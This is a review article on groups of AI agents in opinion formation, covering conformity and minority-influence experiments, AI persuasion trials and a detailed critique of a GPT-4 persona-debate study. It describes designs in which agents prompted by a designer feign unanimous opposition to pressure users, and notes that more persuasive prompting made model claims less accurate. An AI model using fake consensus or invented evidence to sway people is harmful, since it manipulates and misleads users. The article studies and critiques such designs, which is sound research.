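# Groups of AI agents in opinion formation and deliberation

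## How several AI voices can change a person's opinion

Some programs let a person discuss a contested question, such as a new tax or a vaccination rule, with several AI agents at once instead of a single chatbot. An AI agent here is a language model (a program that generates text) with a name, a role and its own turns in the conversation. Most agents also have a persona, which is the character, profession or viewpoint that the designer instructs them to adopt, such as a sceptical economist or a nurse close to retirement. Researchers in social psychology, political science and human-computer interaction want to know whether talking with such groups makes people better informed or more extreme, or merely makes them feel more pressure to agree.

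A single model can play several agents. A designer can give it a different set of instructions for each agent and show each agent's replies under a different name and picture. The instructions go in a system prompt, a text that the model receives before the conversation and that the user never sees. In *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, Walter (2025) used this method to give OpenAI's GPT-4o two opposite roles. One prompt told it to persuade people toward the middle of an opinion scale, and the other told it to confirm whatever they already believed. Each participant interacted with only one of the two. If both appeared on the same screen under different names, a user would see two agents disagreeing, even though the same model wrote both sides.

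### Two families of design

In an argumentative design, the agents present differing arguments and the user weighs them. Suppose a woman asks whether her city should close its centre to cars. Two agents respond, Mara with the persona of a shop owner and Tom with that of a doctor. Mara says, "Half my customers drive in from the villages. Without them I shut by spring." Tom answers, "I treat children for asthma every week, and the villages have a bus." Mara replies that the last bus leaves at six. The woman still has to decide, but she now has claims she can check, such as the time of the last bus.

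A social-group design presents the agents as a group, so the number who agree or disagree is itself a signal. The same woman writes that she opposes the closure. "I'd close it," Mara replies. "Same here," writes Tom, and a third agent, Ines, adds, "Looks like you're the only one against." None of them gives a reason, so the woman learns only that all three disagree with her. *Understanding Compliance and Conversion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Collectives* (Lee and Lee, 2026) reports an experiment of this kind, in which three agents in one condition all opposed the stance that the participant had just reported.

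In real systems, agents that agree with each other usually give arguments as well, so it is hard to tell whether the arguments or the number of agents changed the user's opinion. Psychologists studying human groups had the same problem in the 1950s, and their attempts to get around it produced most of the theory that researchers now apply to AI agents.

### Pressure and evidence

Asch (1955), in *Opinions and Social Pressure*, seated a student among six to eight others and asked each to say aloud which of three lines matched a fourth. The others were accomplices, and on 12 of 18 rounds they all gave the same wrong answer. People who do this task alone err less than 1 per cent of the time. Facing the unanimous group, 123 students agreed with the wrong answer in 36.8 per cent of their choices, although about a quarter never did.

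Asch then varied the number of opponents. Students gave wrong answers 3.6 per cent of the time with one opponent, 13.6 per cent with two and 31.8 per cent with three. Adding more made almost no difference, and fifteen opponents caused no more errors than three. Unanimity mattered far more than group size. A single partner who answered truthfully cut errors to a quarter of their former level. Errors still fell to 9 per cent when the lone dissenter picked a line that was *worse* than the majority's choice. If the partner joined the majority after six rounds, the student's errors rose to about the level of someone who had never had a partner. If the partner instead left the room for an appointment, the effect of their support partly lasted.

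If AI groups work the same way, replacing one of three agreeing agents with a dissenter has a larger effect than adding seven more who agree. In an early test of group size with AI agents, summarised by Lee and Lee, the pressure was likewise strongest with three. But comparing lines on a card has a correct answer that anyone can see, unlike forming an opinion on immigration, where a person who changes their mind after hearing others may be acting sensibly.

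Asch's interviews already suggested that conformity had more than one cause. Some students had concluded that they were wrong and the group was right. Others wanted to avoid spoiling the experimenter's results, or to hide what they thought was a defect in themselves. Deutsch and Gerard named these causes in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955), and the field still uses their terms. Under normative influence, people change what they say or think to fit in with others. Under informational influence, they change it because they take others' opinions as evidence about reality. The two usually occur together, but a person can voice agreement without believing it, or accept an opponent's testimony without wanting to please them.

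To separate informational influence from social pressure, Deutsch and Gerard put 101 students through versions of Asch's task in which each student had 24 chances to copy a wrong answer. Face to face with three accomplices, students made 7.08 such errors on average. In a second version, partitions hid the students from each other, they answered by pressing buttons, and an assistant controlled the light bulbs that showed the others' supposed answers. Errors fell only to 5.92. Much of the effect therefore persisted without face-to-face contact, and Deutsch and Gerard attribute the remaining errors largely to informational influence. Some students had not understood that their answers were anonymous, so a little social pressure probably remained. A third version kept the partitions and bulbs but told students that they belonged to a team and that the most accurate teams would win theatre tickets,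 yet errors more than doubled, to 12.47. The groups were small, but seven of the 15 students in the team version mentioned feeling obliged to the others, compared with none of the 13 in the comparison group.

In their 1955 paper, Deutsch and Gerard observed that a person might also revise a judgment after consulting "a measuring or computing machine", and that this "could hardly be called a normative influence". On that view, a group of AI agents should influence a user only through information, since the user has nothing to fear from a program's disapproval. The team version of the experiment suggests some caution. Its students saw only light bulbs, yet one sentence of instruction about belonging together was enough to double their errors. However, they believed that other people were operating the bulbs, while someone talking to openly artificial agents has no such belief.

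In the anonymous version of the same experiment, students made 1.37 errors on average if they first wrote their own answer on a sheet of paper, 3.90 if they wrote it on an erasable pad that no one else could ever read, and 5.92 if they wrote nothing down. Experiments on AI persuasion routinely ask participants for their opinion before the conversation, to compare with their later answer, but that question may itself make people harder to persuade.

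### The dissenter who does not give way

The French psychologist Serge Moscovici argued that a minority can persuade people provided it is consistent, even though it lacks the numbers to make them uncomfortable and has little credibility at first. *Minority Influence* (Butera, Falomir-Pichastor and colleagues, 2016) reviews the experiments. In the first, from 1969, four participants and two accomplices judged the colour of blue slides. When the accomplices called every slide green, participants said "green" in 8.42 per cent of their answers, against 0.25 per cent in a control group. When the accomplices called a third of the slides blue, the figure dropped to 1.25 per cent. In a later study with the proportions reversed, a consistent majority drew 40.16 per cent "green" answers, far more open agreement than the minority had won.

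Moscovici claimed that a stubborn minority can later change a person's private view, even without public agreement and without the person noticing. He called this conversion. According to Moscovici and Personnaz (1980), in *Studies in Social Influence*, a person who disagrees with a majority compares answers ("why don't I see what they see?") and pays little attention to the object itself. When a minority disagrees, people assume it is wrong, but its persistence makes them look at the slide again to check, and they may come to see what the minority sees.

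Moscovici and Personnaz tested this with afterimages, the complementary colours that people see on a white screen after staring at a coloured slide. Someone who really saw green should report an afterimage nearer red-purple. An accomplice called a blue slide green, and the experimenter told participants that either 18.2 or 81.8 per cent of earlier viewers had agreed with her. Afterimages shifted toward red-purple only when she appeared to be in the minority, and a second experiment found the same pattern. Moscovici and Personnaz called the phenomenon "more suggestive than it is firmly established". Each condition had only 18 people, and the two groups already differed in the opposite direction before any influence, so some of the reversal may be regression to the mean. Butera and colleagues describe replications that found the shift with majorities too, or only among participants who had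 grown suspicious, which suggests that any strange answer makes people stare harder at the slide.

The evidence better supports a weaker version of the theory. A 1994 meta-analysis cited by Butera and colleagues concluded that minorities have more influence on private and indirect measures than on public ones, but it did not support the idea that majorities produce only outward compliance. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth studied how dissent affects problem solving rather than which side prevails. In Nemeth's experiments, people who heard a dissenting minority found more correct solutions that nobody in the group had proposed, even when the minority was mistaken. This finding may be more useful for an AI panel, because it gives a reason to include a dissenting agent even if the user never agrees with it.

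### What the user brings along

*Confirmation Bias* (Nickerson, 1998) reviews people's tendency to seek, notice and believe what fits the views they already hold, usually without being aware of it. This bias affects both how people choose evidence and how they weigh it. Argumentative designs address the choice of evidence, because the opposing agent presents its objection whether or not the user would have looked for one. This may help, since people who list reasons only for their own side can generally give reasons for the other when an experimenter asks.

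How people weigh arguments is harder to correct from outside. Nickerson cites work in which many people rated one-sided arguments as better than two-sided ones, and studies in which children and young adults ignored evidence against a theory they favoured or interpreted it as support. A user can watch a balanced debate between two AI agents and still conclude that their own side won.

Persuasion can also arouse reactance, which is resistance to what feels like a threat to one's freedom to choose. *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion*, a review of why persuasion fails, treats reactance as a motive to restore the threatened opinion or behaviour. According to *When Visual Communication Backfires*, attempted persuasion is the threat that most interests communication researchers. People may respond by arguing back or belittling the source, and *Do Counter-Narratives Reduce Support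 for ISIS?* adds the "boomerang effect", in which they come to like what the message warned against.

Reactance, the urge to resist perceived pressure, makes the effect of a larger group hard to predict. Three agents that urge the same view seem to offer more evidence and create more pressure to conform than one agent does, but they are also more irritating. Agents that disagree with each other make it clear that the choice is the user's, which should provoke less resistance, but they also put less pressure on the user to adopt any one view.

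### Why agreement among similar agents is weak evidence

It is reasonable to treat other people's agreement as evidence when they reached their opinions separately. Deutsch and Gerard noted in passing that three uncertain judges who agree are more reliable than one. How much more reliable they are depends on how strongly their mistakes are correlated.

Suppose that *n* agents each estimate some quantity, that each estimate has an error with variance *s*², and that the errors of any two agents have correlation *r*. The average of all the estimates then has variance *s*²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. An average of *m* fully independent estimates would have variance *s*²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent estimates:

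*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Five agents count as five independent opinions when *r* = 0, as 1.67 when *r* = 0.5, and as about 1.09 when *r* = 0.9. In the last case, the four extra agents together add less than a tenth of an independent opinion. Adding more agents hardly helps, because *m*, the number of independent opinions, can never exceed 1/*r*, which is 1.11 when *r* = 0.9. That value of *r* is illustrative, not measured, but a high value is a fair starting assumption for agents that run on one model, because they share its training data and blind spots. Agents that read each other's messages may also drift toward a common view, which would raise *r* further.

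Nickerson explains that an observation supports a hypothesis only if it is more probable when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. If a designer has instructed three agents to oppose whatever the user says, they will oppose a user who is right exactly as often as one who is wrong, so their unanimity is no evidence either way. The user cannot see the instructions and therefore has no way of knowing this.

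Telling users that the AI voices are not independent might not be enough either. Many of the students who gave in to the majority in Asch's experiments suspected that the others were "sheep" who had followed the first speaker, but they went along anyway.

All of this applies to votes, but much less to reasons. If one agent mentions that the last bus leaves at six, the user can look it up, and the fact is worth the same whether one model or five produced it. This is the best argument for argumentative designs over social-group designs, at least for users who check such facts.

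### Four outcomes that studies run together

Reports on these systems often state that agents "changed opinions" or "reduced polarisation". Those phrases can cover four different results.

In a hypothetical example, two people start at 2 and 6 on a seven-point scale with a midpoint of 4. After talking to agents that defend position 7, each moves up one point, to 3 and 7. The *opinion shift*, which is movement toward the agents' position, is one point for both. Only the second person shows *individual polarisation*, which is movement away from the midpoint, because the first moved closer to it. The *gap between people* stays at four points. If the agents had moved both people to 7, the gap would have closed, but both would hold the most extreme position.

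These numbers don't measure whether either person knows more or answers factual questions more accurately. Measuring that requires a test with correct answers, but many studies instead ask participants how much they feel they learned. A person can learn a good deal and stay at 2, or move from 2 to 6 because of false claims.

### How much a single AI voice achieves

A single chatbot can already change opinions considerably, so any effect of several agents has to be compared with that. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults each talk with one of 19 models, in conversations covering 707 political issues. Conversations with GPT-4o moved opinions by about 9 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 6.1 points for a 200-word text by the same model. A month later, between 36 and 42 per cent of the conversation's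 effect remained. The most effective instruction to the models was to supply facts and evidence. However, the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

Results were more uneven in election experiments. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her, while one supporting Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points toward him. In Canada and Poland, opposition voters shifted by around 10 points.

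Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found smaller effects, of roughly 2.5 to 4 points, on immigration and on teachers' political views in American schools. They also found no clear advantage for a six-turn dialogue over one generic message, in a study large enough to detect a difference of 2 points. That conflicts with the gain of about 3 points that Hackenburg and colleagues measured. The choice of issues may explain the conflict, since people had long since taken sides on both American topics, but nobody has shown this. Argyle and colleagues also caution that participants moved closer to their opponents' position but generally did not come to respect those opponents more.

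Walter's two trials, from the German research institute ZEW, directly aimed to moderate people's opinions. In the first, 811 Americans discussed aid to Ukraine with a chatbot for up to six minutes. Of those who talked to the moderating chatbot, 32.8 per cent moved toward the midpoint, against 9.1 per cent in the control group; most people in both groups did not move. Walter estimates that polarisation fell by about 20 percentage points, and the effect was still detectable a month later. The gap between liberals and conservatives also shrank, from 1.86 to 1.58 scale points. Walter calls the control chatbot neutral, but it was prompted to strengthen people's existing views. It does not seem to have pushed many people away from the midpoint, since only 6.7 per cent moved that way, but it may have stopped some from moving toward it, which would make the moderating chatbot look more effective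 than it was.

The second trial, on immigration, compared a chatbot with human persuaders, who could earn a one-dollar bonus, and with a static list of the same arguments. Polarisation fell by about 10 percentage points in each group, and Walter found no significant difference between them. People enjoyed the chatbot most, but their enjoyment made no difference to how far they moved. The trial had no untreated group. Walter had also excluded everyone who began at the midpoint, and a person who starts at 1 or 7 can only move inward, so careless second answers alone would produce some apparent moderation. The drop among people who talked to a human was not statistically significant on its own (p = 0.143).

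In this trial's AI conversations, each additional argument went with less movement toward the middle. Walter suspects that extra arguments add little information and become annoying. But the causation could equally run the other way. In the first trial, the prompt told the chatbot to continue until the participant was convinced, and the second trial worked similarly, so participants who were harder to persuade may have received more arguments. A panel of agents will nearly always produce more arguments than a single agent, and testing whether the extra arguments reduce movement toward the middle would require an experiment that fixes their number in advance.

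## A debate among AI personas compared with a pro-and-con search engine

A debate among AI agents takes longer to produce than a list of existing pro and con arguments, so it should offer something the list does not. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Experience*, had 40 people use both a debate among GPT-4 personas and a search engine that sorts arguments into pro and con, and tracked their eye movements as they read. In the paper's final version, people using the debate did not pay significantly more attention to opposing arguments than when they used the search engine, nor did they change their beliefs more. An earlier version, based on the same experiment, had reported an advantage for the debate. The conclusions differ because the researchers changed how they measured bias and tested for it.

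### A round table written by GPT-4

The user types in a topic, such as "Should humans colonize space?", and GPT-4 proposes five personas, which might include a space scientist, an environmentalist and an economist. Shi and colleagues instructed it to assemble a round table that covers the key perspectives and to give each speaker a title, an emoji and a short background. They chose titles instead of names so that nobody would mistake an agent for a real individual. Users can rewrite or delete any persona, request another one or invent their own, as one student did by adding a cat to the debate on animal testing.

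When the user starts the debate, the first agent receives the topic, its title and background, and a request to argue concisely for its stance. Each later agent also receives the transcript so far and an instruction to keep debating the others. Replies are written in bullet points and limited to 200 words. A round ends when every selected persona has had one turn, and the user can then change the personas and start another. Users can save an argument to a summary page by clicking the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button next to it. They choose who speaks but cannot join in, so no agent addresses them or responds to their opinion. This keeps the system close to a pure argumentative design, with little of the pressure that a group can put on someone who disagrees with it.

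Shi and colleagues left stances out of the persona descriptions because tying an opinion to a background risks caricature, and the prompts they print don't assign stances either. Whether an economist favours a higher corporate tax therefore depends on GPT-4, and the prompts don't guarantee that five personas will split evenly. Users also have to guess a new persona's stance until it speaks. Shi and colleagues labelled the personas' stances after the experiment and excluded neutral ones when they compared attention to the two sides.

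Yian Wong (2024), a co-author who built the system, describes its development in a master's thesis, *Exploring Multiple Perspectives to Mitigate Cognitive Biases through an Integrated Interface*. Wong reports that a reply took 10 to 15 seconds on average, so one round with five personas took about a minute. People who tried the system told Wong that extra rounds added less and less, because the agents repeated their own points instead of answering the others. Students in the experiment, who ran an average of 1.9 rounds per topic, made the same complaint.

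### The search engine

The comparison system, ArgumentSearch, comes from the Technical University of Darmstadt. Stab, Daxenberger and colleagues built it on about 400 million English web pages (*ArgumenText*, 2018). The engine first retrieves pages that contain the query's keywords. One neural network then checks every sentence on the best-matching pages to identify arguments about the topic, and a second labels each argument pro or con. The user sees the arguments in two columns, each with a link to its source page. For "self-driving cars", the engine checked 621 sentences from 20 pages and found 98 arguments in favour and 66 against.

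Shi and colleagues chose this engine over Google because it always shows both sides, which makes it a more demanding comparison for balance. To assess the quality of its results, Stab and colleagues had three students compare 1,529 retrieved arguments with lists experts had written for the debate website ProCon.org. The engine found 89 per cent of the experts' arguments, but the students judged 47 per cent of its results to be nonsense, not an argument, or on the wrong side. The wrong side alone accounted for about 12 per cent.

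Some of the engine's problems come from analysing sentences individually. *Towards Full-Fledged Argument Search* (2021), a paper presenting a rival method, criticises the engine for neglecting context and returning "rather shallow arguments". For example, an attack on coal may be an implicit argument for wind power, but a program that reads one sentence at a time can easily miss the connection. *ArgumenText* (2020), a later report on the same project by Daxenberger, Schiller and colleagues, adds that the engine ranks sentences by its classifier's confidence, although users might prefer to see the best arguments first. In the self-driving-car example, the same sentence about safety, fuel and congestion appears twice near the top of the pro column.

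The classifiers may have improved before Shi and colleagues ran their experiment, but several participants still complained about irrelevant material. GPT-4, by contrast, writes fluent, connected arguments on any topic. If quality of presentation matters, the debate should have had an advantage in this comparison.

### Forty students and eight topics

The participants were aged 18 to 34 and mostly university students. Each received $30 for a laboratory session of up to two hours. After a practice task, they all used both systems, with four topics on each, in random order. Comparing each person's results on the two systems removes stable differences between people, such as reading speed.

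The eight topics came from ProCon.org. Four were broadly about policy: abortion, the corporate income tax, a universal basic income and a ban on TikTok in schools. The others were animal testing, space colonisation, the safety of e-cigarettes and whether violent video games contribute to youth violence. About 20 people explored each topic on each system, and nobody saw the same topic on both.

Before each task, participants reported their stance, their confidence in it and their familiarity with the topic, and afterwards they reported stance and confidence again. The paper describes the stance question as a five-point scale from very opposed to very supportive, but the questionnaire in its appendix offers only supportive, neutral or opposed. A three-point question cannot detect a shift from "very" to "somewhat" opposed, the kind of small change one would expect from a few minutes of reading.

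### Measuring attention and belief

An eye tracker records fixations, the moments when the gaze rests on one spot, and researchers can count them or add up their durations. Shi and colleagues treated more time spent reading opposing content as a sign of weaker confirmation bias.

Users of the debate system choose their speakers, so the two sides may differ in size. The final analysis corrects for this with a ratio. If *T* is the attention that a person gives to one side and *n* is the number of personas on it, then

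attention ratio = (*T*<sub>opposing</sub> / *n*<sub>opposing</sub>) / (*T*<sub>opposing</sub> / *n*<sub>opposing</sub> + *T*<sub>agreeing</sub> / *n*<sub>agreeing</sub>)

"Opposing" here means opposed to the user's prior stance. Suppose a student spends 60 seconds reading two opposing personas and 120 seconds reading three agreeing ones. That is 30 seconds per opposing persona and 40 per agreeing persona, so the ratio is 30/(30 + 40), or 0.43. The opposing personas' share of total reading time is only 60/180, or 0.33. A ratio of 0.5 means the average opposing persona got as much attention as the average agreeing one.

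The correction is reasonable if the question is how people read the material in front of them, but it hides how little opposing material they may have chosen. A student who picks four agreeing personas and one opponent, and reads each for 30 seconds, scores a balanced 0.5 even though 80 per cent of the reading confirmed what they already thought. The ratio can even suggest a preference for the other side when the student gave both sides equal time. If someone spends 90 seconds on two opponents and 90 seconds on three allies, each opponent gets 45 seconds and each ally 30, so the ratio is 0.6.

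A more basic problem is that attention may not indicate open-mindedness. People may read an argument slowly because they are considering it or because they are looking for its flaws. Researchers cannot distinguish the two from eye movements, so someone determined to refute every opponent would also appear open-minded.

Belief change, a simpler measure in principle, compares a person's stance before a task with their stance after it, so a move from "somewhat opposed" to neutral is a change of one point on the five-point scale. The results depend heavily on whether the score records the direction of the move, and on what that direction is measured against. The earlier version of the paper used three different scores, which matter for its conclusions.

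### No advantage for the debate

The average attention ratio, measured by fixation count, was 0.526 with the debate and 0.547 with the search engine. Belief-change scores averaged 0.40 with the debate and 0.47 with the search engine. Both averages were slightly higher with the search engine, but neither difference was statistically significant.

Both attention ratios are above 0.5, so with either system participants read the average piece of opposing content a little more than the average piece that agreed with them. If confirmation bias means a preference for reading agreeable arguments, these students showed none on average, and the debate had no bias to reduce. They may have been unusually curious, or they may have read more conscientiously because they were in a laboratory. Shi and colleagues designed the system for people who already want to explore different views, and it is hard to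 show that a system reduces bias in people who don't have it.

The data make a large benefit unlikely, but they do not show that the systems are equally good. Exclusions and averaging left 37 people in the final comparison. A paired comparison of that size has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is nearly half a standard deviation or more, so the study could easily have missed a modest benefit.

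The shifts of 0.40 and 0.47 also don't show that either system changed anyone's mind, because the study had no control group that only answered the stance question twice or spent the same few minutes reading about something else. Some people give a different answer the second time because they hesitated between two options, and others because they guess that the researchers hope to see a change, so it is unclear how much of the shifts would have occurred anyway.

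The study also had no condition with a single chatbot. The two systems it compared differ in almost every respect. The debate system generates text, has speakers who respond to each other, and lets users pick the participants. The search engine retrieves isolated sentences, which users can only search and filter. The comparison therefore cannot isolate the effect of personas, although Shi and colleagues present it as a way to do so. If the debate had done better, GPT-4's prose might have been the reason. A natural test of whether several speakers add anything would be to compare the debate with a single agent that laid out both sides in equally good prose.

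### Whom the students invited

The students read both sides fairly evenly, but on average they chose about one fewer opposing persona than agreeing personas. That is a substantial difference when a round has only a handful of personas. If confirmation bias played a part in this experiment, it seems to have affected which speakers the students chose.

The tilt may not reflect the students' own preferences, because GPT-4 proposed the first five personas. If it tends to write economists, teachers and scientists who hold views common among American students, users who accepted the default panel would get the same tilt without preferring it. Users rarely edited the personas. In the earlier analysis, they made 0.19 edits per round, although they also generated about one new persona per round. Separating the model's tilt from the users' would require knowing how many opposing personas were available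 each time.

Interviews suggest that people chose personas in different ways. Some students deliberately balanced the sides, and one kept generating personas until an opponent appeared. Another, who knew little about space colonisation, started with two supporters to learn about the possible benefits and added other perspectives later. Starting with supporters can be a sensible way to learn a new subject, provided that the user also hears from opponents before stopping.

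Students who chose more opposing personas also changed their beliefs more, with a correlation of 0.38, which accounts for about 14 per cent of the variation in belief change. Because the students selected their own panels, this does not show that a system should add opponents. Someone with a weakly held opinion may both invite critics and change their mind, perhaps with any system. An experiment that assigned the number of opponents at random could settle this. Even then, people might respond differently to critics they invited than to imposed critics, who are more likely to provoke reactance.

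The attention ratio excludes the most one-sided panels. If a student selects no opposing personas, the formula divides by zero, so Shi and colleagues dropped trials in which users had chosen only one side. The ratio also excludes trials in which the student began with a neutral stance, because no content then counts as opposing. These exclusions reduced the number of trials from 312 to 225, a loss of more than a quarter.

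The analysis treats a session as missing data if the user invites only allies and reads nothing else. This is awkward for a study of confirmation bias, since such a session is the clearest example of the problem the system should solve. The exclusion also affects the two systems unequally, because only the debate lets a user remove one side by choosing the speakers, whereas the search engine shows both columns. Leaving out one-sided panels therefore probably makes the debate look better than it would in ordinary use, and even so it did not outperform the search engine.

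### The claim about people prone to bias

The final abstract does report one benefit of the debate, "a buffering effect against bias caused by individual cognitive tendency". The idea is that people's general proneness to confirmation bias affects how they use the search engine, but the debate weakens this influence. Shi and colleagues measured each participant's proneness with a published questionnaire, on which scores ranged from 0.34 to 0.88 with a median of 0.6.

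With the search engine, people who score high on the questionnaire might give much less attention to the other side than people who score low. Buffering would mean that this gap is smaller in the debate. The statistical test for this is the interaction between proneness and system, and the two interaction terms have p-values of .085 and .150, both above the usual threshold of .05. The first would be mildly encouraging if someone had predicted it in advance and planned a larger study to confirm it. But it is weak as the main positive finding of a paper that tested several other hypotheses first.

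In the earlier version, a buffering effect seems to be present but is not. Participants with different proneness scores differed significantly in their total fixations on agreeing and opposing content when they used the search engine (p < .001), but not in the debate. Shi and colleagues concluded that the search engine "activates" people's bias. However, a difference in total reading is not evidence of confirmation bias. Proneness would have to change the *balance* between the two kinds of content, and the same analysis found no such interaction in either system.

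One passage of the earlier version places the questionnaire before the tasks, and another places it after all eight. If the second is correct, participants described their own open-mindedness shortly after spending an hour reading arguments on both sides, which may have affected their answers.

None of this rules out buffering. With 37 people, an interaction is even harder to detect than a simple difference between systems. It would still be useful to know whether debates help the most biased users, who presumably need them most. A study designed to test this would deliberately recruit people with high and low scores instead of dividing student volunteers by score afterward.

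### How the earlier analysis found a benefit

Shi and colleagues posted five versions of the paper between December 2024 and September 2025. In the abstract of the third, from April 2025, they wrote that the debate reduced confirmation bias more than the search engine did. The abstract of the fifth omits this claim, although the title still includes "Reducing Confirmation Bias". In an accompanying note, they report a "complete reanalysis using a revised methodology".

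The earlier analysis asked, separately for each system, whether people read opposing content more than agreeing content:

| System | Fixations on agreeing content | Fixations on opposing content | Extra attention to opposing content | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 83.1 | 94.8 | 14% | Yes |
| Search engine | 277.7 | 307.4 | 11% | No |

These counts are adjusted for the length of the text. From the last column, Shi and colleagues inferred that the debate made people more willing to engage with opposing views than the search engine did. That doesn't follow, because the earlier analysis never tested whether the gaps in the two systems differ. The 14 per cent gap in the debate was statistically significant and the 11 per cent gap in the search engine was not, but the two are almost the same size. Opposing content received 53.3 per cent of the fixations in the debate and 52.5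 per cent in the search engine. The final analysis correctly compares the two systems directly, and the debate's apparent advantage disappears.

The final analysis also averages each person's trials before comparing the systems. A student's four trials are not independent, because a slow reader is slow in all of them. Some tests in the earlier version have 139 degrees of freedom (roughly, the number of independent observations left for estimating the noise). With 39 people, that is possible only if the tests treated repeated trials as separate observations, which can make chance patterns look significant.

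The new ratio and the exclusion of one-sided panels may also have mattered, since the result changed from slightly favouring the debate to slightly favouring search. Neither version shows how much each change contributed. Because the result reversed when the researchers handled the same data differently, the difference between the two systems was probably close to zero all along.

The earlier findings on belief also need careful reading. Shi and colleagues first recorded whether a person's stance had changed at all. It had in 37.5 per cent of debate trials and 31.8 per cent of search trials, which was not a significant difference. They then recorded the direction of the change, and finally multiplied the change by the average of the person's confidence before and after the task. Under this last score, a student who moves up two points and whose confidence rises from 3 to 5 gets 2 × 4 = 8,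 and one who moves down one point and whose confidence stays at 2 gets −2.

The systems did differ significantly on the weighted score, which averaged −0.34 after the debate and 0.30 after the search. Participants became less supportive in 39 debate trials and more supportive in 21. With the search engine, they became less supportive in 19 trials and more supportive in 32. The score records support for the proposition in the question, such as raising the corporate tax, although the paper sometimes describes the result as people becoming less attached to their previous stance. A student who already opposed the tax and came to oppose it more strongly counts as "less supportive", even though this is individual polarisation, which a debate is supposed to prevent.

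Most of the effect came from two topics. After the debate on corporate tax, 13 of 20 people were less supportive, compared with 4 of 20 after searching. For the claim that violent video games contribute to youth violence, the numbers were 11 and 3. Across the other six topics, 15 people became less supportive after debates and 12 after searches, so the effect does not look like a general property of debates.

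One explanation is that GPT-4's personas made a stronger case against these two propositions than for them. Shi and colleagues suggest something similar, and they acknowledge that nobody had checked the system for bias across topics and personas. If they are right, the panel leaned toward one side, and a user would have had trouble noticing because five personas with different professions give an impression of breadth, even though one model wrote all their arguments.

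In the same analysis, familiarity with a topic predicted belief change much better than the choice of system did. With each step up the five-step familiarity scale, the odds of changing one's stance fell by almost half. People who know a subject have probably met the standard arguments before, so a panel that repeats them offers little new. The interviews fit this explanation. One student changed position on animal testing after reading something they had not considered, that other technologies could provide comparable data without harming animals. The same student kept their original view on the corporate tax after finding that the opposing personas mostly relied on trickle-down economics, which the student thought was weak.

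### Arguments without sources

That student could not easily check whether the technology works as well as animal testing. Factual accuracy was one of the main goals of Wong's original design, and Wong planned to achieve it through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches the web and gives the model the results before it writes its reply. The version used in the experiment had no retrieval. Wong reports that a single reply could take as long as five minutes with retrieval switched on, which would make one round with five speakers take up to 25 minutes.

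Dropping it made the debate usable, but it also made the agents' reasons harder to check, which removes much of the advantage of an argumentative design. ArgumentSearch is cluttered, but it links every sentence to a published page, so a sceptical reader can check who wrote it. In the debate, an "economist" or a "teacher" may cite evidence that GPT-4 has made up, and readers have no way to tell it from real evidence. Several students said they trusted expert personas more because experts would supply facts and evidence. An expert title changes the style of the answer and perhaps which arguments the model selects, but it gives the agent no more access to facts than the cat persona has.

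The experiment did not test whether participants learned more or whether the claims that persuaded them were true. The search engine may have taught people more with its dull list of linked sentences, or students may have remembered the debate better because the personas answered one another's arguments. Shi and colleagues propose adding retrieval and reliability labels for each statement to future versions. They recognise that a debate can do harm on questions that science has largely settled, since giving each side a speaker makes a fringe position look respectable. For such topics, they suggest keeping the variety of personas but letting them present different evidence for the same conclusion. That would avoid false balance, but the agents would then all agree, and the user would again face pressure from a unanimous majority.

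## Panels of AI characters and roles that help a user examine an opinion

In the round table that Shi and colleagues tested, users picked the speakers but could not speak themselves. Other designers have let the user speak, so the agents can respond to what the user writes. A father who supports a school phone ban because of his son's marks can then hear an objection about marks instead of a general speech on technology. Taking part also exposes him to more pressure, because agents that can answer him can also flatter him or unite against him.

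Most of these designers want users to examine an opinion, whether or not they change it. Their evidence so far is mainly what small groups of users said about the experience.

### Characters meant to burst a filter bubble

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *See Widely, Think Wisely*, set out to design a system of several agents that would burst filter bubbles, the narrow range of content people see when software keeps recommending what they already like. Nguyen (2026) starts from this system in *Dinner party conversations with an LLM*, a bachelor's thesis from Leiden University. Nguyen describes the agents as characters who differ in age, gender and occupation and use persuasive techniques to get users to engage with other views. Users found the opposing views unpleasant, yet they interacted most with the character whose opinions they liked least.

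That result is promising for anyone who worries that people will avoid disagreement. But neither the amount of interaction nor reading time shows whether a user wants to understand a character or defeat it in argument. Shi and colleagues list a 2024 paper by Zhang and colleagues, very probably this one, among studies of AI personas that relied mainly on users' own reports. Shi and colleagues tracked eye movements to avoid that limitation, although the final analysis found no significant advantage for their debate.

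Nguyen's own objection is that a panel of characters can look varied without containing much disagreement, because two people of different ages and professions can hold the same opinion for the same reasons. Later designers have tried to make the agents differ in other ways, such as by giving them different underlying models, different tasks in the conversation, or opposed moral principles.

### A moderated discussion with two models

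In 2025, Musi, Kökciyan and colleagues proposed building language models that argue with their users, so that people can practise critical thinking. They called such models "reasonable parrots", a play on "stochastic parrot", critics' term for a program that strings words together by probability without understanding them. A reasonable parrot would follow three principles from argumentation theory: relevance, responsibility and freedom. These principles resemble the rules of pragma-dialectics, a school of thought in which arguments must bear on the point at issue, people must defend their claims when challenged, and nobody may stop another party from raising or doubting a view.

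In *ARGSBASE*, Turkstra, Nabhani and Al-Khatib (2026) present a discussion tool that they describe as aligned with this proposal, which Al-Khatib also co-wrote. They demonstrated the tool in March 2026 at EACL, a European computational linguistics conference. Its connection to the proposal is fairly loose, and they plan to base later versions more explicitly on a specific theory.

The user talks with three agents, a moderator (DeepSeek V3) and two "deliberators" (Command R and Llama 3.3) that discuss the topic with the user, while a fourth (DeepSeek R1) takes notes. The screen shows which model wrote each message. Because each agent runs on a different model, their mistakes may be less correlated than if they all ran on one, but Turkstra and colleagues did not test this.

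The user starts by proposing a topic. After that, nobody may speak twice in a row, the user gets at least one of every three turns, and each model must speak at least once every five. When the rules allow more than one next speaker, the moderator's model chooses. Turkstra and colleagues wrote some of the rules into ordinary code because the model had not followed all of them. The user can type only on their turn, so they cannot interrupt, but they also do not have to manage the discussion.

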